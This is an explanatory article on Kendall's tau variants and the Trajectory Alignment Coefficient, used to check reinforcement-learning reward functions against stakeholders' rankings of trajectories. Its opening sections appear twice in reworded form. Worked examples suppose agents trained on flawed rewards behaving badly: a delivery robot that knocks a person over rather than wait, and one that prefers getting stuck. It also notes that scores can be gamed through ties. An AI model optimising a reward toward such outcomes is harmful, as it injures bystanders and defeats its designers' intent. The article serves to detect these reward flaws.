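# Rank agreement statistics for checking a reward function against stakeholder orderings

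## What is compared when a reward function is checked against an ordering

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to every step of the agent's behaviour. Engineers write this function by hand or fit it to human judgments, and they often get it wrong, so the agent learns behaviour they did not intend. An easy way to look for errors before training is to ask a stakeholder, a person with a stake in the outcome, to rank a few possible behaviours, and then check whether the reward function ranks them the same way. Rank agreement statistics express how well the two rankings match as a single number. The usual starting point is Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall published in 1938.

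### How a reward function puts behaviours in order

A trajectory is one complete record of what an agent did and what happened. Its return is the total reward that the reward function gives it, usually with a lower weight on later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The trajectory with the higher return ranks higher.

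This ordering depends on the discount factor. Suppose one trajectory earns a single reward of 10 on its eleventh step and another earns 6 on its second. Without discounting, the first ranks higher. With γ = 0.9, the first is worth about 3.5 and the second 5.4, so the order flips even though the reward function is unchanged. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning rewards from several people's preferences, therefore gives two agreement scores, one on plain returns and one on discounted returns. *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for physical robots, adds up the rewards of each recorded run without discounting. An agreement score is hard to interpret without a stated discount factor.

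An agent that behaves the same way twice may, by chance, get two different trajectories. The items to rank are then trajectory distributions, or lotteries over trajectories, such as a 90% chance of a safe arrival and a 10% chance of a crash. A reward function ranks lotteries by expected return, which is the sum of each trajectory's return multiplied by its probability.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a general result that some orderings over trajectories cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function, meaning one that looks only at the current step. For example, suppose a person wants a robot to keep to one side of a corridor, whichever side that is, and so ranks left-left and right-right above left-right. If the reward depends only on the robot's side at each step, with x for left and y for right, the three undiscounted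 returns are 2x, 2y and x + y. The mixed run scores halfway between the other two, so it cannot rank below both. An imperfect agreement score may therefore mean that the reward function needs memory of earlier steps, which adjusting its weights cannot provide.

### Counting pairs

Kendall's method breaks both orderings into pairs. Two trajectories form a concordant pair if the reward function and the stakeholder put them in the same order, and a discordant pair if they put them in opposite orders. If either side ranks the two equally, the pair is tied and counts as neither. With n trajectories there are N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Write P for the number of concordant pairs and Q for the number of discordant ones. When there are no ties,

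tau = (P − Q) / N

which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. An order drawn at random scores 0 on average.

Many people find pairwise accuracy easier to read. This is the share of pairs that the reward function orders as the stakeholder does, or P/N. Without ties every pair is either concordant or discordant, so Q = N − P, and substituting gives

tau = (P − (N − P)) / N = 2(P/N) − 1

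Tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. *Signal and Noise* (2025) derives the same identity for rankings of language models and then uses accuracy throughout. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, also prefer accuracy for testing automatic measures of translation quality, because they consider a scale from −1 to 1 hard to explain. A tau of 0.8, for example, means that 90% of the pairs agree, though it is easily misread as 80%. The identity fails when there are ties, which the two common versions of tau, tau-a and tau-b, treat differently.

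Pearson correlation is of little use here because it measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and the stakeholder has supplied only an order.

### The published form of the check

Comparing preferences in this way began as a pass-or-fail test. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox and colleagues took reward functions from published work on self-driving cars and computed the return of two trajectories, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Any sensible stakeholder would prefer the parked car. They could do this calculation for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return.

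A single reversed pair shows that a reward function is faulty, but not how much of the ordering it gets wrong. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) measure the degree of agreement with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). The calculation starts from pairs of trajectories or lotteries that a person has compared, and uses the returns of the same items to determine which member of each pair the reward function ranks higher. It then counts the concordant pairs (P) and discordant pairs (Q) and applies tau-b, which equals (P − Q)/N for N pairs without ties. The TAC is intended for a domain expert who can recognise good behaviour and is working with an engineer who has to write the reward function. Muslimani and colleagues also tried out the score with practising engineers.

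The main advantage of the TAC is that it doesn't need a ground-truth reward, meaning a second reward function already known to be correct. Earlier measures do need one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC, a distance between two reward functions. EPIC rewrites each function in a standard form, so that certain harmless differences cancel out, and then correlates the two sets of rewards over a chosen spread of situations. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) presents a family of distances, also called STARC, that cancel a wider class of harmless differences before measuring the gap. Both methods suit benchmarks, where the experimenter wrote the true reward. Outside benchmarks, such a comparison is rarely possible, as Gleave and colleagues point out. An engineer who already had the correct reward function would usually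 not need to write another.

The EPIC distance bounds how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward function, provided that the chosen spread of situations covers those the agent will meet. STARC distances bound the worst-case loss from above and below. A TAC score gives no such guarantee because it describes only the pairs that somebody compared. Skalse and colleagues object to every method that tests a learned reward on a fixed set of data, because an agent that optimises the reward moves into situations that the data did not contain. The objection seems right to me about guarantees, and it is a good reason to include strange and bad behaviour in the set.

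## What is compared when a reward function is checked against an ordering

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function sets the reward by assigning a number to each step of the agent's behaviour. Engineers write this function by hand or fit it to human judgments, and they often get it wrong, so the agent learns to do something they didn't intend. An easy way to look for errors before training is to ask a stakeholder, someone with a stake in the outcome, to rank a few possible behaviours, and then check whether the reward function ranks them in the same order. Rank agreement statistics measure how well two such orders match and give the result as a single number. The usual starting point is Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall published in 1938.

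### How a reward function puts behaviours in order

A trajectory is one complete record of what an agent did and what happened. Its return is the total reward that the reward function gives it, usually with a lower weight on later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The trajectory with the higher return ranks higher.

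This ordering depends on the discount factor. Suppose one trajectory earns a single reward of 10 on its eleventh step and another earns 6 on its second. Without discounting, the first wins by 10 to 6. With γ = 0.9, the first is worth about 3.5 and the second 5.4, so the order reverses even though the reward function is unchanged. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning rewards from preference feedback, therefore gives two agreement scores, one on plain returns and one on discounted returns. *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for physical robots, adds up the rewards of each recorded run without discounting. An agreement score is hard to interpret unless the discount factor is stated.

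Because of chance, an agent that behaves the same way twice may produce two different trajectories. Each item to rank is then a trajectory distribution, or a lottery over trajectories, such as a 90% chance of a safe arrival and a 10% chance of a crash. A reward function ranks lotteries by expected return, which is the sum of each trajectory's return multiplied by its probability.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a result that some orderings over trajectories cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function, meaning one that depends only on the current step. Suppose a person wants a robot to keep to one side of a corridor, whichever side that is, and so ranks left-left and right-right above left-right. If the reward is x for each step on the left and y for each step on the right, the three undiscounted returns are 2x, 2y and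 x + y. The mixed run's return is always halfway between the other two, so it cannot rank below both. An imperfect agreement score may therefore mean that the reward function needs a record of earlier steps, in which case adjusting its weights will not fix it.

### Counting pairs

Kendall's method breaks both orderings into pairs. Two trajectories form a concordant pair if the reward function and the stakeholder put them in the same order, and a discordant pair if they put them in opposite orders. If either side ranks the two equally, the pair is tied and counts as neither. With n trajectories there are N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Write P for the number of concordant pairs and Q for the number of discordant ones. When there are no ties,

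tau = (P − Q) / N

which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. A random order scores 0 on average.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward function orders as the stakeholder does, or P/N. Without ties every pair is either concordant or discordant, so Q = N − P, and substituting gives

tau = (P − (N − P)) / N = 2(P/N) − 1

Tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so a tau of 0.8 means that 90% of the pairs agree, though it can easily be misread as 80%. *Signal and Noise* (2025) derives the same identity for rankings of language models and reports accuracy because it is easier to interpret. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, also prefer accuracy in their work on automatic measures of translation quality. The identity fails when there are ties, and the common versions of tau handle ties in different ways.

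Pearson correlation is of little use here because it measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and the stakeholder has supplied only an order.

### The published form of the check

Knox and colleagues used an earlier, pass-or-fail form of preference comparison in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They computed the return of two trajectories under reward functions from published work on self-driving cars. In one trajectory, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. They presumed that any appropriate set of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash trajectory a higher return.

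A single reversed pair shows that a reward function is faulty, but not how much of the ordering it gets wrong. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) measure the degree of agreement with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). TAC takes the pairs of trajectories or lotteries that a person has compared, determines which member of each pair has the higher expected return under the reward function, and uses tau-b to compare these results with the person's preferences. Without ties, tau-b is (P − Q)/N, where P is the number of pairs on which the two agree, Q is the number on which they disagree, and N is the total. TAC is meant for a domain expert, who can recognise good behaviour, working with an engineer, who has to write the reward function. The researchers also tried it out on practising engineers.

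The main attraction of the TAC is that it needs no ground-truth reward, meaning a second reward function that everyone already accepts as correct. Earlier measures do need one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC, a distance between two reward functions. EPIC rewrites each function in a standard form, so that certain harmless differences cancel out, and then correlates the two sets of rewards over a chosen spread of situations. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) presents a family of distances, also called STARC, that cancel a wider class of harmless differences before measuring the gap. Both suit benchmarks, where the experimenter wrote the true reward. Such a comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks, as Gleave and colleagues point out, since an engineer who had the correct reward function would usually not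 need to write another.

The EPIC distance bounds how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward function, provided that the chosen situations cover those the agent will meet. The STARC distance bounds the worst-case loss from above and below. A TAC score gives no such guarantee, because it describes only the pairs that somebody compared. Skalse and colleagues raise this objection to any test of a learned reward on a fixed set of data, because an agent that starts to optimise the reward moves into situations that the data did not contain. That is a good reason to include strange and bad behaviour in the set. Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that differ in kind, and they generated theirs with partly trained agents.

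Researchers often use the TAC with a ground-truth reward anyway. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) both score learned reward functions against the true one, which stands in for the person. The second paper's method scored higher than the others in two of three simulated tasks, but on the third, a running cheetah, it scored 0.60 and an older method, PEBBLE, scored 0.88. *Position* is closer to the original purpose because it builds a ranking of robot runs from human pairwise judgments. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) likewise had a domain expert pick the better video clip in each of 148 pairs.

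A person's ordering can also depend on what they are shown. Reward-learning methods commonly assume that people prefer the clip with more reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes instead that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the behaviour falls less far short of the best available decisions. A short clip of a robot starting well from a bad position could have low reward but also low regret. Showing complete trajectories from a common start removes much of this ambiguity.

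### Changes that leave the order alone

Two different reward functions can rank every trajectory the same way. A useful score should be the same for both, and the TAC is when the functions differ by either of two common changes, provided that some easily overlooked conditions hold.

The simpler change is positive rescaling. Doubling every reward doubles every return, so the trajectories stay in the same order. Adding a constant c to every reward also preserves the order if all trajectories go on forever, because each return rises by c/(1 − γ). But it can change the order when trajectories end at different times. Suppose a delivery takes 20 steps and has a return of 10, while a run in which the robot gives up after 5 steps has a return of 0. Without discounting, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the delivery's return to −10 and the other run's to −5, so giving up now ranks higher. Muslimani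 and colleagues therefore prove their result only for infinite trajectories.

The other change is potential-based shaping, a standard way to speed up learning by adding hints. The engineer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher the closer the robot is to its destination. The new reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory these additions nearly all cancel. The potential of each state on the way enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign and the same discount, when it leaves. Over an endless trajectory with bounded potentials, only the potential of the first state remains:

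G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

If all trajectories begin in the same state, shaping subtracts the same number from every return, so the order does not change. Lotteries must instead share a start-state distribution, so that the average potential at the start is the same for all of them.

The order can change when trajectories start in different places. For example, suppose one trajectory starts at a depot and has a return of 5, and another starts at a loading bay and has a return of 3. If the depot has a potential of 4 and the loading bay has a potential of 0, the returns become 1 and 3. This reverses the order, although the agent's best course of action from each place is unchanged. Muslimani and colleagues prove that whenever two start distributions differ, some potential will produce such a reversal. They fixed the start state in their own tests for this reason.

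Recordings that stop early cause another problem. Gleave and colleagues show that shaping adds γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the return of a trajectory of T steps, and the first term vanishes only as T grows. Muslimani's team tested the TAC in a grid world that cuts off each episode after 200 steps, and they trained with a discount factor of 0.99. At those settings, about 13% of the final state's potential would remain in the return, which is enough to reverse the order of two trajectories with close scores. For tasks with a real ending, the usual remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero.

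A harmless change to a reward function can also alter its TAC score. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens half the time. One reward function gives 1 for the push whatever happens. Another gives 2 if the door opens and 0 if it stays shut. The expected reward is the same, so every policy (every rule the agent might follow) has the same expected return under both. Skalse and colleagues include changes of this type, along with shaping and positive scaling, in their exact list of changes that preserve the ranking of policies. But the second reward function ranks a trajectory in which the door opened above an otherwise identical one in which it did not, while the first ranks them equally. The two can therefore get different TAC scores on single trajectories because of chance outcomes the agent does not control.

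### What lotteries add

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with a small driving task. A reward function gives a successful trip a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth item is a lottery with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so the reward function puts it above staying parked:

- Reward function: success, lottery, parked, crash
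- Stakeholder: success, parked, lottery, crash

Four items make six pairs. Five are concordant, and one, the lottery against the parked car, is discordant. Tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and the pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 83%.

Without the lottery, the reward function and the stakeholder put success, parked and crash in the same order, so all three pairs agree and tau is 1. Tau would still be 1 if the crash penalty were 1 point or a million, because a ranking of these three outcomes tests only whether a crash is worse than staying parked. Adding the lottery tests whether the penalty is large enough. With the other returns fixed, a crash has to score below −90 for the 10% gamble to rank below the parked car. If the stakeholder would also refuse a crash risk of one in a thousand, the crash has to score below −9,990. Each lottery adds one inequality, and several lotteries with different odds can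 confine the size of the penalty to a narrow range.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences over lotteries meet four consistency conditions, the expected value of some utility function reproduces them. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to compare the sizes of preferences without numbers. If a person is indifferent between a coin toss for W or Z and a coin toss for X or Y, they prefer W to X by as much as they prefer Y to Z. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that preferences over all lotteries determine the reward on every reachable step, up to positive scaling and shaping that treats all start states alike. Error-free comparisons of single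 trajectories give only ordinal information, which can be too little to identify the best policy in environments with chance.

A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still weigh them badly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* applied a lottery test to the two reward functions that had correctly ranked the parked car above the crash. The test finds the crash rate at which driving would be no better than staying parked. Both reward functions failed. For the more cautious one, that rate was about 2,000 times the paper's rough estimate for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds.

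Lotteries are harder for stakeholders to judge, since a 10% risk is harder to assess than a video clip. People's choices between gambles may also break von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. If they do, a discordant pair that involves a lottery may reflect the person's attitude to risk, which no expected return could match, so it makes sense to ask that person again with different odds.

### Six runs of a delivery robot

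We can compare statistics using a slightly larger example. A robot carries parcels through an office building, always from the same depot. The stakeholder ranks six trajectories from best to worst, with no ties. Two candidate reward functions give these trajectories the following returns.

| Trajectory | Stakeholder's rank | Top-swap return | Bottom-swap return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast delivery | 1 | 9 | 10 |
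| B: slow delivery | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| C: delivery with a scuffed box | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| D: return without delivering | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E: stuck in a corridor | 5 | −20 | −60 |
| F: knocks a person over | 6 | −50 | −50 |

The top-swap reward function includes a penalty for motor wear that is just large enough to rank slow delivery above fast delivery. The bottom-swap reward function deducts a point for every second of delay. A stuck robot loses 60 points before someone fetches it, while a robot that knocks a person over loses a fixed 50.

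Six trajectories make 15 pairs. Each reward function orders 14 pairs correctly and one incorrectly. The first gets A and B the wrong way round, and the second does the same with E and F. Both score (14 − 1)/15 = 13/15, or 0.87, with a pairwise accuracy of 93%, but only the second, the bottom-swap reward function, ranks hurting someone above getting stuck.

The scores are equal because the formula gives every pair a weight of 1/15, so exchanging two neighbours lowers tau by 2/15 anywhere in the list. Tau depends on how far the items move, but not on their position in the list or the harm at stake. Exchanging A and C makes three pairs discordant and lowers tau to 0.6, as does exchanging D and F. Exchanging A and F makes nine pairs discordant and lowers it to −0.2.

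Which of the two mistakes would do more damage depends on what the robot can do. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent whose reward function ranks the best of three states correctly but reverses the other two. The agent behaves perfectly until a change in the environment puts the best state out of reach, and then it heads for the worst. A robot trained on the bottom-swap reward would likewise make fast deliveries, as the stakeholder wants, while its path was clear. But if someone blocked a corridor for more than 50 seconds, the robot would lose more points by waiting than by knocking that person over.

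## How tau-a and tau-b treat ties

The delivery robot example had no ties in either reward function's returns or in the stakeholder's ranking, but most real data contain ties. A reward function that rewards only success gives every failure the same return, and a person comparing two video clips may call them equally good. When there are ties, the versions of Kendall's tau give different scores for the same data, and papers do not always make clear which version they used.

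### What a tie can mean

A stakeholder who calls two trajectories equal may be indifferent between them. They may instead suspect that one is better but find the difference too small to judge, as with two deliveries a few seconds apart. Or they may have no opinion, perhaps because the clip does not show what the robot hit.

These answers should affect the score differently. If the person is indifferent, the reward function should give the two trajectories about the same return. If the difference is too small to judge, one order is right but nobody knows which. If the person has no opinion, the pair can't test the reward function, so the engineer should leave it out.

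The TAC can distinguish missing opinions from ties. As Muslimani and colleagues define it, the person ranks one member of a pair higher or calls the two equal, and pairs without an answer are not counted. A questionnaire without a "can't say" button can erase this distinction, because people with no opinion will then press "equal".

Some studies don't allow ties. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, the expert picked a winner in every pair. An indifferent person who has to choose is effectively choosing at random. Muslimani and colleagues prove in that paper that labelling errors need not change which reward function fits best, but the proof requires each label to be more likely right than wrong, and a random choice is equally likely to be either. One simple way to find pairs where the person is indifferent is to show the pairs again later with the clips swapped, since a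 person with a real preference will usually repeat it.

### The formulas

With ties, the pairs fall into five groups. P and Q are the concordant and discordant pairs, as before. Let X be the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, Y the number that only the stakeholder ties, and Z the number that both tie. Then N = P + Q + X + Y + Z, and

tau-a = (P − Q) / N

tau-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

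gamma = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

Tau-a, tau-b and gamma have the same numerator, so they always have the same sign. Gamma divides it by the number of pairs that neither side ties, and tau-a divides it by the total number of pairs. Tau-b's denominator is at least gamma's and at most tau-a's, so tau-a is never further from zero than tau-b, and tau-b is never further from zero than gamma.

In tau-b, P + Q + X is the number of pairs on which the stakeholder has a strict preference, and P + Q + Y is the number of pairs whose two members get different returns from the reward function. Tau-b divides by the geometric mean of these two counts.

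Somers' D divides by just one of them. For checking a reward function, the useful version is

D = (P − Q) / (P + Q + X)

which covers the pairs on which the stakeholder has a preference and ignores the rest. The mirror-image version divides by P + Q + Y. Multiplying the two versions and taking the square root gives the size of tau-b.

Tau-c is meant for orderings with different numbers of levels, such as a pass-or-fail reward against a full ranking. Its formula is 2m(P − Q) / (n²(m − 1)), where n is the number of trajectories and m is the number of distinct levels in whichever ordering has fewer. Deutsch and colleagues print it without the factor of 2, which halves the score.

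### A reward that pays only for the best run

Suppose a reward function gives the robot 1 for trajectory A, the fast delivery, and 0 for everything else. Engineers call such a reward sparse. The stakeholder still ranks A to F strictly. The five pairs that include A are concordant, and the reward function ties the other ten:

tau-a = 5/15 = 0.33

tau-b = 5/√(15 × 5) = 0.58

gamma = 5/5 = 1

Gamma is 1 because the reward function never reverses the stakeholder's ordering of a pair, but this is little evidence that the reward is safe to use. The reward function gives the same return for a slow delivery as for knocking a person over, so a robot that can't deliver fast has no incentive to avoid the person. Tau-a includes in its denominator the ten pairs that the stakeholder ranks but the reward function ties. Tau-b includes them in only one of the two factors in its denominator, so its value falls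 between tau-a and gamma.

No two-valued reward can reach a tau-b of 1 against a strict ranking of six items. The best one rewards only the three deliveries, A, B and C. It has nine concordant pairs and six ties, for a tau-a of 0.60 and a tau-b of 0.77. Its tau-c is 1, because tau-c compares the reward function with the best score possible with two reward levels. An engineer who deliberately chose a pass-or-fail reward might prefer tau-c. I would still want to see tau-a and tau-b, since the reward gives the robot no reason to prefer one tied item over another.

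### A stakeholder who ties three runs

Now let the stakeholder rank A first, then B, C and D as equals, then E, then F. The reward function gives six different returns and has everything else in the right order. That makes 12 concordant pairs and 3 that only the stakeholder ties:

tau-a = 12/15 = 0.80

tau-b = 12/√(12 × 15) = 0.89

gamma = 12/12 = 1

Somers' D is also 1, because the reward function is right wherever the stakeholder has a preference. It was 0.33 in the sparse case. Somers' D is the only one of the four coefficients that penalises a reward function for missing a preference but not for separating trajectories that the stakeholder ties.

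If the stakeholder had no opinion on the three pairs and the engineer left them out, all 12 remaining pairs would be concordant and every coefficient would be 1. Answering "can't say" instead of "equal" for these pairs on the questionnaire therefore raises tau-a by 0.20 and tau-b by 0.11.

Next, suppose the reward function also gives B, C and D the same return, so that it reproduces the stakeholder's ordering exactly. Tau-b rises to 12/√(12 × 12) = 1, because its formula excludes pairs that are tied in both orderings. Tau-a stays at 0.80, because those pairs still count in N but add nothing to the numerator. When an ordering has ties, tau-a is therefore below 1 even if the reward function matches it exactly.

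| Case | Tau-a | Tau-b | Gamma | Somers' D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward pays only for A | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Reward pays for A, B and C | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Only the stakeholder ties B, C and D | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| Both tie B, C and D | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward gives all six the same return | 0 | undefined | undefined | 0 |

None of these coefficients gives positive credit for a matching tie. Suppose a stakeholder compares 20 separate pairs and calls 18 of them equal. The reward function ties the same 18, gets one of the other two right and gets the last one wrong. With P = 1 and Q = 1, every coefficient is 0, although the two sides agree on 19 pairs out of 20. Deutsch and colleagues therefore proposed an accuracy that counts matching ties as correct:

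accuracy = (P + Z) / N

This gives 95% in the example. It also treats a broken tie as an error, so the reward function that separates B, C and D scores 80%, and the one that ties them scores 100%.

### Reference ranking or equal partner

Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain why Kendall ended up with two coefficients. In the statistical tradition, a tie means uncertainty, because a strict order exists but the scores are too coarse or noisy to reveal it. Others treat tied items as truly equal in rank, as in sport, where two athletes can share second place. Rank-biased overlap, a measure covered in a later section, originally treated ties this second way.

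Under the uncertainty view, tau-a is the average value tau would take if all the ties were broken at random. Each tied pair is equally likely to become concordant or discordant, so on average it adds 0 to the numerator, but it still counts in the denominator. For the sparse reward, random tie-breaking can give values from −0.33, with B to F in reverse order, to 1, with everything in order, and the average is 0.33. Corsi and Urbano report that Kendall meant tau-a for measuring the accuracy of one ranking against a reference, and tau-b for measuring the agreement between two rankings when neither is the reference. Tau-b corrects the score for the information lost to ties.

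A stakeholder's ordering seems to serve as a reference, because the engineer changes the reward function when the two disagree. This favours tau-a, as do two practical arguments.

Tau-a makes candidates easy to compare because its denominator is constant on a fixed set of pairs, so the reward function with the larger P − Q always scores higher. Under tau-b, tying more pairs can raise a reward function's score. For example, a detailed reward function that orders all 15 robot pairs and gets 4 of them wrong has a tau of (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47 in either version. This is higher than the sparse reward's tau-a (0.33) but lower than its tau-b (0.58).

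Breaking ties at random also leaves the expected tau-a unchanged. Suppose an engineer adds a tiny random number to every return of the sparse reward. This breaks the ten ties at random and adds no information about what the stakeholder wants. The expected tau-a stays at 0.33, while tau-b falls from 0.58 to an expected 0.33. Deutsch and colleagues' accuracy rises from 33% to an expected 67%, because on average half of the broken ties match the stakeholder's ordering by chance.

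The argument for tau-b is that a stakeholder's ties can be real judgments of equality. If B, C and D really are equally good, there is no hidden order for tau-a to average over, and its score of 0.80 for an exact copy is misleading. An engineer who saw that score might look for a fault that isn't there. Tau-b is also the natural choice when neither ordering is the reference, as when Muslimani and colleagues suggest using the TAC to compare two reward functions.

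Neither tau-a nor tau-b quite fits when the stakeholder's ordering is the reference and some of its ties reflect true indifference. Somers' D fits better, as long as the reward function does no harm by breaking those ties. It often does none, because the robot just picks one of two equally acceptable outcomes, but breaking a tie can matter when there is risk. Suppose the stakeholder is indifferent between B, the slow delivery, and D, coming back without delivering, while the reward function gives B a return of 8, D a return of 0 and F, knocking a person over, −50. If an attempted delivery has an 87% chance of B and a 13% chance of F, its expected return is 0.46, which is higher than D's, so the robot would attempt it. The stakeholder would gain nothing from the delivery and would not accept any such risk. If the test set has no lotteries to expose this problem, an accuracy that counts broken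 ties as errors is the safer check.

If the stakeholder's ties mean "too close to judge", tau-a is easier to defend. It equals the average score the engineer would get if the stakeholder were forced to choose and picked at random on those pairs. The engineer should then report the highest possible tau-a beside the score. With three tied pairs out of 15, that maximum is 0.80, so a reward function that scores 0.80 has no detectable errors.

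Breaking ties by a fixed rule is worse than using any of these coefficients. Corsi and Urbano warn that search-engine researchers who break ties by document ID inflate the similarity of two rankings, because tied documents then appear in the same order in both. This can easily happen here too. If a file lists the robot's runs from A to F and the sorting program leaves tied items in file order, the sparse reward gets a perfect tau of 1.

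### Different formulas under one name

The TAC has appeared in at least two forms: the original tau-b, and versions that work like tau-a.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used the TAC to discard poor reward functions before training agents for a racing game. They describe it as based on tau-a and compute

(2P − N) / N

for N compared pairs. Without ties this equals (P − Q)/N. The preference labels are 0 or 1, so the data contain no stakeholder ties, but two equal returns still need a rule. Counting such a pair as half a success gives tau-a, which is 0.33 for the sparse robot reward. Counting it as a failure gives (10 − 15)/15 = −0.33. Since Ma and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring candidates, the rule could affect which reward functions they trained whenever returns tied.

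*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* contains both tau-a and tau-b. It defines the TAC as tau-b, then introduces Soft-TAC, a smooth version that a computer can optimise directly. For each pair, Soft-TAC subtracts the return of the other trajectory from the return of the preferred one, multiplies the difference by a constant α and applies tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. The score is the average over all pairs. As α grows, the value for each correctly ordered pair approaches 1 and the value for each reversed pair approaches −1. The paper's proof gives the limit as (P − Q)/N, which is tau-a, but equates it with the TAC.

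The proof assumes that N = P + Q, so it leaves out pairs with equal returns. Since tanh(0) = 0, such a pair adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the average, as in tau-a. For the sparse robot reward, Soft-TAC therefore approaches 0.33, while the paper's definition of the TAC gives 0.58. This gap has little effect on a neural network whose returns almost never tie exactly, but it matters more for a hand-written reward with a few round numbers.

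To compare TAC scores across papers, a reader needs P, Q and the three tie counts. Those five numbers are enough to compute every coefficient in this section except tau-c, which also depends on the numbers of trajectories and levels.

### Constant rewards

If a reward function gives all trajectories the same return, P and Q are both 0. If the stakeholder's ordering has no ties, tau-a and Somers' D are 0/15, or 0. Tau-b is 0/√(15 × 0) and gamma is 0/0, so both are undefined.

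Deutsch and colleagues call this the NaN problem, after the "not a number" value that software returns. It is awkward when researchers average many correlations, each computed on a small set of items. If they skip the undefined ones, a scoring method can raise its average by giving every item the same score wherever it would have done badly. Setting undefined correlations to 0 is sensible, since a constant reward carries no information about the order. In *Ties Matter*, a method that scores every translation the same gets 0 under tau-b, but −1 under an older variant that counts its ties as errors and 0.534 under the accuracy measure that credits matching ties. By that measure's formula, 0.534 must be the share of pairs that the human raters had tied.

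A reward that is constant per step can still give trajectories different returns, because they can differ in length. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues tested a constant per-move reward in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They report a TAC of −1 rather than the 0/0 above, possibly because the runs differed in length. The true reward in this task falls with every step, and the preferred runs came from the better-trained agent. If the constant was positive, slower runs collected more of it, which would reverse every pair and give −1 without any ties.

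This explanation is an inference, since the paper's main text doesn't give the constant's sign or a rule for equal returns. A rule that counts ties as errors would also produce −1. With a negative constant, the same runs would probably score close to 1, because a small penalty per step is a good way to reward speed. With a positive constant of one point per second, the delivery robot could easily score more by getting stuck in a corridor than by making any delivery.

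### Returns that almost tie

A return is usually a sum of many decimal numbers, and two such sums almost never match exactly. Rounding can separate even sums that should be equal. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out very slightly larger than 0.3, so a program that compares the two will count a strict preference. Tau-a and tau-b are then computed with no ties on the reward function's side, and a difference in the sixteenth decimal place counts as much as the difference between a delivery and an injury.

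The usual remedy is to treat two trajectories as tied if their returns differ by no more than a tolerance, ε. The top-swap reward function from the previous section gave the fast delivery 9 and the slow delivery 10. With a tolerance of 1 point, its one discordant pair becomes a tie, so tau-a rises from 0.87 to 14/15, or 0.93, and tau-b rises to 0.97. The more dangerous bottom-swap function also scored 0.87 without the tolerance, and it stays there because its reversed returns, −60 for the stuck robot and −50 for the injured person, are 10 points apart.

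Soft-TAC has a similar effect without a sharp cut-off, because tanh gives small differences little weight. With α = 0.1, the top-swap function scores about 0.77 and the bottom-swap function about 0.67. Part of that gap comes from pairs that both functions order correctly, since a correctly ordered pair adds less to the score when its difference is small.

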